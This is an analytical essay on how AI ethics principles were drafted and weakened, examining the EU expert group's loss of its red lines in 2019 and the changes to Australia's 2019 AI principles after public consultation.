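Newer studies cover texts written after generative AI became widespread, though they mix principles with laws. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 documents that the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, and software grouped the sentences of all 13 into topics. The early EU documents focused on ethics and trustworthiness, and the later ones on enforcement, risk classes and technical compliance. The environment was still underrepresented, and recent EU documents covered it much less than the other bodies' documents did.

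In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues had a language model compare more than 950 laws, standards and other governance documents with a detailed list of AI risks. They chose the model by testing five candidates against six human reviewers, but on only six documents, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that maintains the archive. Many individual classifications may therefore be wrong, though large differences between topics are probably real.

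By March 2026 the project, run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, covered about 1,000 documents. Weak security, failures of governance, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency were the risks that appeared most often. The five that appeared least often were:

- the welfare and rights of AI systems themselves
- dangers from several AI systems interacting
- economic and cultural devaluation
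- the centralisation of power
- environmental harm

The environment and the concentration of power were also rarely mentioned in the first wave, but the archive holds a different kind of document. It consists mainly of American government documents, most of them federal and many only proposed. Some promote AI rather than restrict it, but people who draft bills and regulations usually want to make somebody do something. If they also neglect these two risks, a wish to reassure the public can't be the whole reason that writers of principles neglected them.

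### From a gap to a motive

Authorship is a poor guide to purpose, so Schiff's figures don't establish that companies write to reassure and NGOs write to constrain. Amnesty International and Access Now, human rights organisations with no AI to sell, helped to draft the Toronto Declaration, yet it says only that companies "should consider not deploying" a system whose risk of discrimination is too high or impossible to reduce. Organisations also have several motives at once, as Schiff's typology of motives allows, and a company may name few risks because it intends to act on all of the ones it names.

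Counts are also a poor measure of how strongly a text is worded. On Schiff's scale, a principle that bans a practice and one that only discourages it both score 2. A topic can also become less prominent as the obligations behind it grow. Golpayegani and colleagues found that accountability was less prominent in the EU's AI Act and related documents than in the earlier ethics guidelines, with compliance and enforcement taking its place. Unlike the guidelines, the Act binds companies, though they argue that it still leaves gaps in holding some developers responsible. Measuring strength requires scoring a text against a fixed list of requirements, as Roger Clarke did with Australia's draft principles.

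Jobin's team took its categories from the documents, so it could not detect a risk that no drafter mentioned. Schiff's team added topics from its own knowledge, which could help it find omitted risks, but only ones it had already thought of. The MIT project started from a separate list of risks, so it could record that a subject such as the welfare of AI systems received little coverage. Any such list still reflects someone's view of what drafters should have covered, as Hagendorff's change of mind about existential threats shows.

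Hagendorff's explanation of the common core doesn't depend on public relations. He observes that the most frequent topics are those for which engineers have technical remedies or can develop them. Computer scientists can express fairness and privacy mathematically, and companies had already released software for detecting bias. Drafters with a technical background may have written about the problems they knew how to solve.

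Whether a problem has a technical fix explains only part of this pattern. The common good appears in 16 of the 22 guidelines, though no software delivers it. Energy use is an engineering problem that designers can measure and reduce, yet it falls under hidden costs, which only two of the guidelines discuss.

Existing public worries may better explain which risks the principles name. By 2018 newspapers had reported widely on biased algorithms and misuse of personal data, so a company that left out fairness or privacy would have looked evasive. Naming those risks and promising a remedy would reassure readers. Far fewer readers were asking about AI's electricity use, so raising it would have created a new worry. If so, a long list of familiar risks is compatible with either winning acceptance or constraining developers, and better evidence comes from risks that drafters removed despite pressure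 to include them.

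## How did the European Union's 2019 guidelines lose their red lines?

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It asked the group's 52 members to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment. The group published the guidelines on 8 April 2019. An early version had contained red lines, meaning uses of AI that it ruled out regardless of their benefits, but the final version has none. Readers can use a draft the group published halfway through, and several participants' later accounts of the arguments, to test whether industry pressure, the consensus rule, the deadline or honest disagreement best explains the loss.

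### Three versions

Two members, Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, had the job of defining the red lines. Metzinger was a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Bergmann developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Bergmann organised several workshops and settled on forbidden areas that included scoring citizens as in China, automated identification by facial recognition, AI systems that operate in disguise, and research on autonomous weapons.

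A draft that leaked before publication had a section on "Red Lines for the application of AI". Freshfields, a law firm that took part in the group's workshops, described the section in its note *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* as a non-exhaustive list of applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The note quotes none of the entries, so it shows that the group had drafted prohibitions but not how broad each one was.

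The group released its first public version on 18 December 2018. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) renamed the red lines "critical concerns". The subjects were much the same: identifying people without their consent, covert AI systems, mass scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. A fifth heading covered possible longer-term dangers. The members admitted at the top of the section that they "did not reach agreement" on how far these uses raised concerns, and asked the public for comments on that point. They also warned that they might shorten the list.

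The December draft still contained one flat prohibition, in a passage on citizens' rights several pages before the section on critical concerns: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." In the later section, the group was milder about the same practice, writing that general scoring of people's "moral personality" by public authorities endangers their freedom, "especially when" the authorities act disproportionately or without a legitimate purpose. The two passages are inconsistent, perhaps because somebody softened the list of concerns without checking the rest of the text.

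The April guidelines also dropped the sentence on government scoring. Their passage on citizens' rights states only that AI could harm those rights and that they need safeguarding. In December, the list of concerns came at the end of the first chapter, before the practical requirements. The April version moved it to the end of the document, after examples of how AI could help with climate change, health and education.

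The red lines had already become concerns in the December draft. The public consultation opened only when that draft came out, so it can't explain the change. It closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's web page *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). At most, the comments could explain why the group did not restore the red lines afterwards.

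### What changed between December and April

| Subject | December 2018 | April 2019 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Automatic identification raises "strong concerns" unless existing law or core values clearly justify it; the default assumption is that people have not consented | It must have a clear basis in existing law; where that basis is consent, people need a practical way to give it | Firmer on legal basis, but the default assumption is gone |
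| Covert AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine; otherwise those who control AI could manipulate humans "on an unprecedented scale" | People should always know, for instance through clear disclaimers | Duty kept, warning about manipulation cut |
| Citizen scoring | Governments must never score citizens systematically; general moral scoring by public authorities is a concern | General moral scoring by public authorities or private actors is a concern; any scoring needs a clear justification | Ban cut, private actors added |
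| Autonomous weapons | Danger of an arms race and of losing human control; support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position; a remark that such weapons could spare children | Same dangers and same support; no remark about benefits | Slightly stronger |
| Long-term risks | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI as examples, each with its own footnote | A general paragraph that calls for regular assessment; the examples are in one footnote, which adds that many consider them unrealistic | Much weaker |

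The scoring row shows that the April wording was weaker than December's for governments but covered more organizations. The December prohibition applied only to governments, so it would not have covered a company that rated people's character for landlords or employers. The April wording covers that company and requires that people who cannot opt out of a score be able to challenge and correct it. But a government that wanted to score its citizens could now argue that it had a clear justification, which the December prohibition did not allow. On a scale from 0 for an omitted risk to 3 for a prohibition, government scoring fell from 3 to 2.

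The 2019 guidelines dropped the only favourable remark in the weapons passage. In December the group had noted that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage in an armed conflict, "e.g. saving selectively children". Anyone trying to make AI more acceptable to the public would have had a reason to keep that sentence, although even an enthusiast might have cut it for its clumsy wording.

The discussion of long-term risks lost the most detail between December and April. The December footnotes warned that artificial consciousness, if possible, might create large amounts of suffering, and that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan already had the declared aim of building it. They also warned that an AI able to design its own more powerful successors might drift away from human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in. The drafters conceded that such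 scenarios might be very improbable, but argued that the harm could be so great that society should spend money on learning more about them. In April, the main text kept only this general argument, so a reader who skipped the footnote would not learn what the danger was.

Elsewhere in the document, several changes made the guidelines less flattering to AI. In the December summary, the group took it as given that "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks". The final text drops that claim and says instead that the overall benefits of AI systems should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. The group also dropped its principle of beneficence, under which it had credited AI with "generating prosperity, value creation and wealth maximization". In December it had written that environmentally friendly AI "may be considered part of" the principle of avoiding harm, but in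 April it gave the environment more prominence by including environmental well-being in one of the seven requirements.

The group also added a section on what to do when principles conflict, which includes the closest thing in the final text to a red line. Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, points out that under this section some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form".

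Metzinger's complaint that the document no longer contained any "non-negotiable ethical principles" is therefore too strong. He was more careful in slides dated 19 March 2019, which the European Parliament published. He wrote there that no non-negotiable red lines remained, but granted that some situations might allow no acceptable trade-off. The distinction matters to developers because a company that sells facial recognition to shopping centres could have looked up its product in a list of forbidden uses. Under the final guidelines, it has to decide for itself whether the product offends human dignity, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it does not.

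### The case against the industry members

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that numerous industry representatives had pushed to erase the term "red lines" from the entire document. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also blamed industry members, who she said were keen to play down the risks of AI. According to Pachl, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, made sure that the term was removed. Digitaleurope is a technology industry lobby association whose members then included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

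The group's membership made such pressure easy. Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies, including Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and only four experts in ethics. With lobby associations, the industry total rises to 26, half of the group. The software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own AI expert, by Digitaleurope, and by the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection, which Pachl found remarkable for a subject so closely tied to the use of data. Metzinger's slides divide the 52 members slightly differently, into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, so the lobby associations must be counted under academia or civil society.

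Both witnesses had something at stake. Metzinger had helped to write the red lines and the passage on long-term risks, so he lost more of his own text than most members did. Pachl's organisation wanted binding law. Both also spoke to the same two journalists. Minutes recording who asked for which deletion would be much better evidence, but both witnesses were present for the discussions, and Pachl made a specific accusation against a named person who had the chance to deny it.

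Bergmann helped draw up the prohibitions even though he worked for Zalando, a company that uses algorithms to sell clothes. But Zalando had little to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons or government scoring. Someone from a company that made identification software might have been less willing to support the prohibitions.

*Ethics washing made in Europe*, an opinion piece by Metzinger published in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* the week the guidelines came out, called the result a case of ethical white-washing. His slides define ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid, deter from or substitute for policymaking. Under this definition, even a text full of red lines would be ethics washing if companies had encouraged the discussion to delay legislation.

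Klöver and Fanta report a fact that supports the charge of delay: the same 52 people were supposed to advise on legislation in a second document, but they stopped discussing it in November 2018 because they feared they would not finish the guidelines in time. Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, gained only a few months. In the December draft, the group expected to deliver its second document in May 2019, and it published it on 26 June. The group also wrote in both versions of the guidelines that it did not intend them to replace regulation or deter anyone from introducing it.

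In a 2021 interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger still described the ethical standards of large European companies as a marketing strategy and a decoration. He said that the companies wanted only voluntary commitments, staged pseudo-debates to gain time, and openly threatened to leave Europe if politicians began to regulate. Such threats would show that companies opposed binding law, but not who removed a heading from a voluntary text in the autumn of 2018.

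His opinion piece also attacked the idea of "trustworthy AI". In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he calls it "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy, and argues that an untrustworthy government with robust AI would misbehave more effectively. He concluded that the phrase was really about developing future markets. Other critics had objected during the consultation that machines cannot be trustworthy. Smuha reports that the group responded by adding a paragraph, which explains that trustworthiness must extend to all the people and processes around an AI system, including those who develop and use it. This answers the conceptual objection fairly well, but not the suspicion that the Commission wanted the phrase in order to sell AI.

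Still, Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best text of their kind in the world. Häggström (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had worked with him on passages that the group did not adopt, quotes Metzinger's praise for the guidelines' "excellent" legal anchoring in European values. But in the details, he thought, the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

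### The coordinator's reply

Smuha describes how 52 people with very different backgrounds learned to agree. She defends the process by arguing that the consensus rule stopped any one group from imposing its views, that nobody wrote a dissenting opinion, and that members often did not split by affiliation.

Smuha's account of the consensus procedure is compatible with Pachl's account of what Bonefeld-Dahl did. The procedure kept companies from simply forcing a sentence into the guidelines against the will of the consumer organisations, but Metzinger and Pachl did not quite accuse them of that. The companies could still make a sentence hard to keep. No single objector had a veto, because the group could vote if consensus failed, and consensus applied to the document as a whole rather than to each statement. But company members and lobby associations made up half of the group, so if they opposed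 a red line together, the others could not count on outvoting them. It was easier to reach agreement by softening the red line into a "concern".

The absence of dissenting opinions is also weak evidence that members were content with the guidelines. A member who refused to sign would have been rejecting a text with some good in it. Metzinger signed, then published his dissent in a newspaper. The guidelines carry a notice on their first page that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them.

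Her point about affiliations is stronger, but it covers only part of the dispute. Her two examples, artificial general intelligence and the principle of beneficence, were not among the prohibited uses. *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, lists lethal weapons and scoring systems among the most controversial questions at the time of the December draft. Members may have split along unexpected lines over superintelligence but very predictable ones over facial recognition.

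She is more persuasive about the consultation, which gave the group conflicting advice on the draft's tone and on artificial general intelligence. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, listed an "overall negative tone towards AI" as the first of five main problems, while others found the draft too optimistic. The group therefore received little public guidance on its most disputed passage, although it had asked for some.

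Where the comments agreed, the group often acted on them, and not always in the companies' favour. Many commenters complained that the draft blurred ethics and law, and some suspected ethics washing. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text. It separated the duty to obey the law from the duty to act ethically, and stressed that a commitment to ethics did not exempt anyone from the law. Commenters also disliked the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", because a framework that covered only European products would leave Europeans unprotected against imported ones, so the group dropped the restriction.

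### Which explanation fits which change?

The changes removed both a ban on government scoring and a favorable comment about lethal autonomous weapons, and none of the proposed explanations accounts well for both.

The deadline explains the missing case studies without any sabotage, although companies might have been glad to see the one on insurance disappear. In December the group promised to show how its checklist would work in four areas: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. Members wanted to test the checklist in practice before releasing it. Smuha writes that there was not enough time for this, and that the group remained sceptical about publishing the checklist by the nine-month deadline.

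Haste is a poor explanation for the removal of the red lines. It may explain why the December draft contained an open admission of disagreement and two incompatible passages on scoring, since the group met on 13 and 14 December and published on the 18th. But the members had already written the red lines, and leaving them in would have taken no extra work. They also held four more meetings before delivering the final text in March, so they had time to restore at least one prohibition.

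Expert disagreement best explains what happened to the passage on long-term risks. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed in. Neither represented a company in the group, although Google had just named Floridi to its short-lived ethics council. According to Smuha, most members accepted that somebody should assess long-term risks, but the group disagreed about whether these included artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents. The compromise closely fits this account, since it kept the general case for vigilance in the text and moved the examples to a footnote that records both opinions.

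Some members may have called these dangers unrealistic because they thought mentioning them would hurt AI's reputation. Pachl's remark that industry members played down risks supports this reading. But the reported threats to leave came from people whose standing depended on their judgement as scholars, and many researchers in 2019 shared their opinion. The consensus rule gave their doubts unusual influence, because losing two respected members out of 52 would have embarrassed the whole group.

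It is harder to attribute the loss of the red lines to scholarly disagreement. Members could reasonably have argued about definitions. A ban on all "citizen scoring" would be absurd, because schools score pupils and authorities keep records on drivers, and banks use automatic identification to catch money launderers. But the drafters had already dealt with much of this problem by distinguishing marks for a specific skill from a general assessment of somebody's "moral personality". Even without agreement on a wide ban, the group could have banned only the second kind of scoring, but it chose to call it a concern.

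The non-binding mandate doesn't explain the change either. It prevented the group from attaching penalties, but an expert can write "do not build this" in a voluntary document as easily as "take care". The mandate did affect what companies risked by signing. In December the group promised a mechanism for companies to formally endorse the guidelines. A company that endorsed a list of forbidden uses would have publicly renounced them, and its customers and critics could have held it to that, whereas endorsing a list of concerns committed it to very little.

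Industry pressure, applied through the consensus rule, is therefore the most likely reason the guidelines lost their red lines. Two members of the group describe this pressure, the group's composition made it easy to apply, and the other explanations fit the evidence badly. The evidence falls short of proof because it rests on the testimony of people who wanted to keep the red lines.

It is less clear why the sentence on government scoring was later removed. Metzinger and Pachl describe a fight over the term "red lines", but not one over this sentence. The legal task force may have cut it while tidying the passage on rights, or somebody may have noticed that it contradicted the section on concerns. Either reason would be innocent. But the group could have resolved the contradiction by strengthening the weaker passage, and instead it kept that passage and cut the stronger sentence.

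The consensus rule could explain the cuts to favourable remarks about AI, even without special pressure from industry. Members had argued over beneficence as well as general AI, and disputed praise was as hard to agree on as disputed warnings. The consultation probably contributed to the cuts, because commenters who thought the draft too optimistic could point to its claim that benefits outweigh risks.

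The group's openly stated wish to win the public's trust is a weak explanation for the missing red lines. The members wrote in December that ethical AI would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake", and they recommended audits partly because these could contribute to "the laymen's acceptance of the technology". But most Europeans would presumably have been reassured to read that nobody may secretly score their character or scan their faces, so a group that cared only about public acceptance would have kept those promises and advertised them.

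Long-term risks are different, because a paragraph on machines that escape human control would only worry the public. So would the deleted warning that people who control covert AI could manipulate humans on an unprecedented scale. The group kept the duty to disclose but cut this reason for it. If the aim of building trust shaped the guidelines anywhere, it was probably in passages like these, though no participant reports that anyone objected to either one because it might alarm the public.

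The December draft also aimed to promote AI innovation, which the word "trust" tends to obscure. The members wanted a climate "most favourable to AI's beneficial innovation and uptake", and said the guidelines were "not meant to stifle AI innovation in Europe". Uptake requires willing suppliers as well as willing customers. Red lines would have pleased customers but hurt suppliers, who had 23 members in the group.

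### The red lines return

Eleven weeks after the guidelines, the group published its second document, the recommendations to governments. Smuha reports that the members called for governments to explore binding regulation to tackle the "critical concerns" from the guidelines. For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, they also asked governments to consider mandatory traceability, mandatory audits and official oversight before a system goes into use. According to Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies that posted a leaked version, the experts used the old term again when they advised defining "red lines" and discussing a possible ban on high-risk applications "with affected stakeholders".

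The press took this as a call for prohibition. Boing Boing (2019) reported that the panel wanted a ban on AI-based scoring and limits on mass surveillance. But Fanny Hidvegi, a member of the group who worked for the digital rights organisation Access Now, called the document overly vague and said it lacked "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms".

The same experts who had avoided the subject in April accepted it in June. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting the second document, and Pachl had predicted that the work would be difficult. This counts against the simplest version of Metzinger's story, in which the companies would not tolerate any mention of a ban. Perhaps some members had thought all along that prohibitions belong in law rather than in voluntary ethics, a respectable position close to Smuha's own. A company may also prefer a legal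 ban to a voluntary one, because the law would bind its competitors too.

A less generous reading is that the June text set no requirements for companies. Governments would "explore" regulation and "discuss" a ban, with further consultation in which lobbyists could take part. A red line in April would have applied immediately to any company that endorsed it. The vagueness that Hidvegi complained about makes this reading at least plausible.

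The Commission was slow to take up the invitation. In February 2020 it published a White Paper setting out options for future law, which disappointed many members of the group. Two of the group's philosophers, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, explained their disappointment in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*. The text beneath the headline asks whether the ethicists in the group were only a fig leaf. The English version, Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, accuses the Commission of failing to listen to its own experts. The EU's AI Act eventually introduced prohibitions, including one on certain kinds of social scoring by both public authorities and private companies.

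## What did consultation change in Australia's AI principles, and what became of them?

Australia's government published a draft set of AI principles in April 2019 and a final set that November. A single department commissioned the draft, collected the comments and settled the final wording, whereas the EU's experts had to reach consensus among 52 members. An objector's veto therefore can't explain any weakening of the Australian text. About 130 people and organisations sent written comments, and many published them, so readers can compare what they asked for with what the department did.

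### A strictly worded draft

Researchers at Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO, wrote the draft as a discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019). The government funded the work in its May 2018 budget, according to CSIRO's *AI Ethics Framework*, and a steering committee drawn from industry, government and community organisations guided it.

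In the paper's opening pages, the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science made the same argument as the minister's press release, that Australia would realise AI's benefits only if its citizens trusted the technology. It then asked the public seven questions, including one for organisations about whether a system built on the principles would meet the needs of their customers and suppliers. It did not ask whether Australia needed new laws or whether some systems should never be built.

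The eight draft principles were stricter than this introduction suggests. In seven of them, Dawson and colleagues wrote that developers or their systems "must" do something. Under the heading "Do no harm", they wrote that "civilian AI systems must not be designed to harm or deceive people". This rule made no exception for useful deceptions, but it did not cover military systems. For unintended harm, they wrote only that organisations "should" minimise negative outcomes.

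They were also frank about failures. In 2016 an Australian government website published supposedly anonymous health records, and researchers found they could identify people in them. A school district in Houston used secret software to assess its teachers and dismissed some of them. An investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American judges, found that its mistakes unfairly marked black Americans as higher risks. But Dawson and colleagues also warned that if "relatively far-fetched scenarios" about self-driving cars dominated the debate and delayed testing, people could die in accidents that the cars would have prevented.

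### What the respondents asked for

The Communications Alliance (2019), whose members include telephone companies, digital platforms and search engines, called the paper constructive and balanced but wanted several principles narrowed. It argued that people should be able to contest an algorithm only if it affects them significantly, because otherwise trivial effects would trigger costly procedures. It saw the same problem with disclosure, arguing that few users care whether an algorithm adjusted a photograph's exposure. It called the draft's accountability rule "not realistic", because someone who releases an open-source model cannot know everything others will do with it, and suggested limiting responsibility to foreseeable effects.

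The Communications Alliance also strongly recommended adding a principle on security, because large stores of data attract criminals. It wanted governments to regulate only after markets had demonstrably failed. Other businesses, in a forum hosted by the accounting firm KPMG, wanted AI to bring shared prosperity rather than merely a net benefit. Their joint submission, which appears on Data Governance Australia's *Artificial Intelligence, Australia’s Ethics Framework* (2019), also held that the victims of a bad decision should not have to contest it alone.

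The most detailed criticism from a rights group is Access Now's submission to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science (2019). Fanny Hidvegi, who sat on the EU's expert group, wrote it with two others. Access Now objected to the first principle in the draft, that a system's benefits must exceed its costs, because it would allow harm to welfare recipients if everybody else saved enough money. It asked the department to replace that principle with a rule that no benefit can justify violating human rights, and to identify areas where the law should not permit AI. It wanted "Do no harm" to cover unintended harm and asked why the principle applied only to civilian systems. It also argued that obeying the law is a precondition for ethics rather than an ethical principle.

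Consumer groups focused on enforcement. ACCAN, which represents consumers of communications services, told the department that existing law could not fully protect people and that compliance and enforcement procedures were necessary. It also asked for AI to be as usable and accessible as possible. CPRC, a consumer research centre, supported the framework "in combination with strengthening laws and regulation" in its *Submission to Department of Industry, Innovation and Science*.

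The national privacy regulator, OAIC (2019), told the department that its paper did not always describe the Privacy Act accurately. It advised looking beyond consent and supported audits or certification by outside bodies. A group of privacy practitioners, whose submission Salinger Privacy (2019) published, was much harsher. They argued that consent is of little use for machine learning because companies usually train their systems on data they collected for another purpose, such as treating a patient or transporting a passenger. The law forbids such reuse by default, with exceptions, so they thought an ethical framework should have addressed when it is right to train AI on people's data at all.

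Academics and lawyers mostly asked for additions. The Gradient Institute, which researches responsible AI, pointed out that the principles did not mention autonomy, people's freedom to make their own choices. McKay, who studies criminal justice, wanted a principle of legitimacy, and the Allens Hub, a group of legal researchers, wanted more on the rule of law. In its *Submission on the Artificial Intelligence* (2019), NSW Young Lawyers broadly agreed with the draft but asked for clarification and some further principles.

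The department published its analysis of the comments with the final principles. According to the summary in CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial*, most respondents supported an approach based on principles. They asked for a flexible framework, more attention to security, practical guidance, and consideration of extra regulation.

### How the principles changed

The final wording below is the department's summary from November 2019, with a few points from the longer explanations underneath it.

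| Subject | April draft | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Benefits for people must exceed costs | Systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment |
| Harm | Civilian systems must not be designed to harm or deceive | Systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risks"; they should not deceive people |
| Law | Systems must comply with all relevant laws | No separate principle |
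| Human rights | No separate principle | Systems should respect human rights, diversity and autonomy |
| Privacy | Systems must protect private data and keep it confidential | Systems should respect privacy rights and keep data secure |
| Fairness | Systems must not result in unfair discrimination | They should not, and they should be inclusive and accessible |
| Transparency | People must be told when an algorithm affects them | People should know when a system affects them significantly, and be able to find out when they are dealing with one |
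| Contestability | There must be an efficient way to challenge an algorithm that affects someone | There should be a timely way to challenge a system that affects someone significantly |
| Accountability | Those responsible should answer for effects, even unintended ones | Those responsible should answer for outcomes, and human oversight should be possible |

The most consistent change was from "must" to "should" in every principle of the summary. In the longer explanations, "must" appears only once, where the department wrote that organisations "must consider the appropriate level of human control or oversight". A company can meet this requirement by considering the matter and deciding on very little control.

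The department may have dropped "must" for a fairly innocent reason. It described the principles as voluntary and aspirational, and officials may have thought the word misleading in a text that nobody has to obey. But Data61's researchers had no power to bind anyone either, and they had used the word freely. The department could also have kept "must" where the law already imposes a duty, as it does for much discrimination.

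The final principles dropped the heading "Do no harm" and dealt with harm and deception under other principles. The draft prohibited only harm by design, so it would not have covered a medical system that injured patients through an honest mistake. The final principle on reliability and safety does cover that system, which partly meets what Access Now wanted, but a manufacturer can now argue that the risk was reasonable. Deception moved to the principle on human-centred values, which lists it with unfair manipulation and unjustified surveillance as a threat to autonomy. The rule on deception now also covers systems that deceive people without having been designed to, but its score fell from 3 to 2 on the scale from 0 for an omitted risk to 3 for a prohibition.

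The word "civilian" also disappeared. Access Now had questioned it, and the Communications Alliance had pointed out that military AI carries even greater risks. The department added nothing about weapons or the armed forces in response, so military AI went from being explicitly excluded to not being mentioned.

Access Now had recommended dropping the principle on legal compliance, and other critics agreed that obeying the law should go without saying, so its removal was not a concession to business. In its place, the department wrote that the principles were meant to complement existing regulation, not replace it. Access Now had also wanted a clear statement that Australia's human rights obligations come first. The department gave human rights a principle of their own, but added that it is "permissible to interfere with certain human rights where it's reasonable, necessary and proportionate".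 Human rights lawyers would recognise this test, and Access Now accepted that rights sometimes conflict. Still, the sentence is an odd choice for a short list of ideals, because it sets out when companies may set a right aside but doesn't specify who decides.

### Whose requests prevailed?

On accountability, companies and their critics each got part of what they wanted. Access Now praised the words "even if the impacts are unintended", while the Communications Alliance wanted to limit responsibility to foreseeable effects. The department removed the words Access Now had praised but did not add the limit the companies had proposed. It also wrote that systems with a significant impact on people's rights should be open to external review.

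The companies did better on contestability. The department adopted the threshold of significance that the Communications Alliance had requested, and applied a similar one to transparency. The request may not have been the only reason, because the EU's experts had also limited the right to an explanation to systems with a significant impact on people's lives. The threshold is sensible for phone cameras, but the department left its meaning to depend on "the context, impact and application" of each system. In practice, this lets the company decide whether its own system is significant enough to challenge.

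Respondents who wanted more on security also got it, as did those who wanted autonomy included. The fairness principle covers accessible AI, which ACCAN had wanted. None of these additions threatened any company's business.

Many of the new headings might have appeared without any consultation. Australia signed the OECD's principles on 22 May 2019, while the consultation was open, and the final Australian headings on well-being, human-centred values and safety are close to the OECD's. The OECD governments also wrote "should". The department also borrowed from the EU's guidelines, which came out three days after the Australian draft. It copied a passage that Access Now had quoted from them, about designing AI to "augment, complement and empower human cognitive, social and cultural skills". The EU's experts had also written that people "must" be able to keep full self-determination. The Australian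 officials changed "must" to "should" and self-determination to "control".

Requests for enforcement were the least successful. The department wrote that the government should add new regulations only where existing rules had clear gaps and the market had failed to address them. This is very close to the Communications Alliance's position, although it may just reflect how the department already thought about regulation. *If society seeks or needs responsible development and use of AI technologies*, a blog post by someone who had made a submission, called the condition remarkable for a technology that the government described as transformative. The blogger argued that it would be rather late to start drafting laws after someone had diagnosed a market failure.

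The department also offered the privacy specialists little. It corrected the draft's mistakes about privacy law by removing nearly all discussion of the law. It did not address the reuse of personal data for training, and its only example of how to maintain privacy was "appropriate data anonymisation". Anna Johnston of Salinger Privacy said this was as simplistic as the draft's reliance on consent, and added that the department had not contacted anyone who wrote the submission.

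The advice on anonymisation is the best evidence that the department made AI sound safer than its own researchers had. In April, Dawson and colleagues had used the failed anonymisation of health records as a warning. In November, officials dropped the warning and recommended anonymisation in the final principles without saying that it can fail. Brevity can explain why they cut the case studies, but not why they added this example. They may have been careless rather than eager to reassure, since anonymisation does reduce risk and the word "appropriate" leaves some doubt about whether it always works.

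### Clarke's score

Roger Clarke, a consultant and visiting professor who had chaired the Australian Privacy Foundation, tested both versions against the same list of 50 principles, grouped under ten themes. He drew the principles from about 30 earlier documents, as he explains in *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI* (2019). They include ensuring that a system's benefits are achievable, not deceiving people, and providing remedies when errors cause harm.

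Clarke (2019), in *Submission to Department of Industry, Innovation & Science re 'Artificial Intelligence'*, found only 12 of the 50 principles (24%) in the April draft, compared with 37 (74%) in the EU's guidelines. He concluded that adopting the draft would seriously harm Australian society and the reputation of the country's AI industry.

The comparison with the EU is rather unfair to Australia. Clarke scored only the draft's core principles (235 words), whereas the EU document includes a long checklist. He reasoned that many organisations want recipes and would read the list without the surrounding discussion. His count is also slightly generous, because it includes the effective operation of complaints processes, which he describes in his notes as only weakly implied.

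In November, Clarke (2019) scored the final text at 13 out of 50, or 26%, in *The Australian Department of Industry's 'AI Ethics Principles'*. He found another 18 principles partly or weakly covered and 19 missing, and summed up the result as a "Bad Fail" of about 40%. The department had written some 1,500 words, more than six times as many as before, and its score rose by one point. The OECD's principles did about as badly, although Clarke had expected them to score comfortably over 50%.

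That single point conceals a larger turnover. Seven of Clarke's principles earned full credit in both versions, five only in April and six only in November:

| Full credit only in April | Full credit only in November |
|---|---|
| Consider less harmful alternatives | Justify the system's objectives |
| Protect physical health and safety | Design AI as an aid to people |
| Interfere with rights no more than is justified | Put safeguards against harm in place |
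| Provide effective remedies | Avoid manipulating vulnerable people |
| Make sure complaints processes work | Make sure the system performs as intended |
| | Test whether its results are valid |

The department seems to have gained points for well-made systems and lost them for limits and remedies. Part of this pattern comes from Clarke's marking. He gave April's draft full credit for remedies but called November's coverage "very partial", although both versions let people challenge a system. The other losses are better founded. All three of April's points for alternatives, physical safety and limited interference came from "Do no harm", and Clarke did not award them for the more cautious sentences that replaced it.

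Clarke's scores measure coverage, not strength, so they don't reflect the change from "must" to "should". He recorded weak wording in a separate appendix, where he noted that the department had used "should" even for things the law requires. In one of his examples, the department wrote that knowing redress is possible "is key to ensuring public trust in AI", but its principles don't require anyone to provide it.

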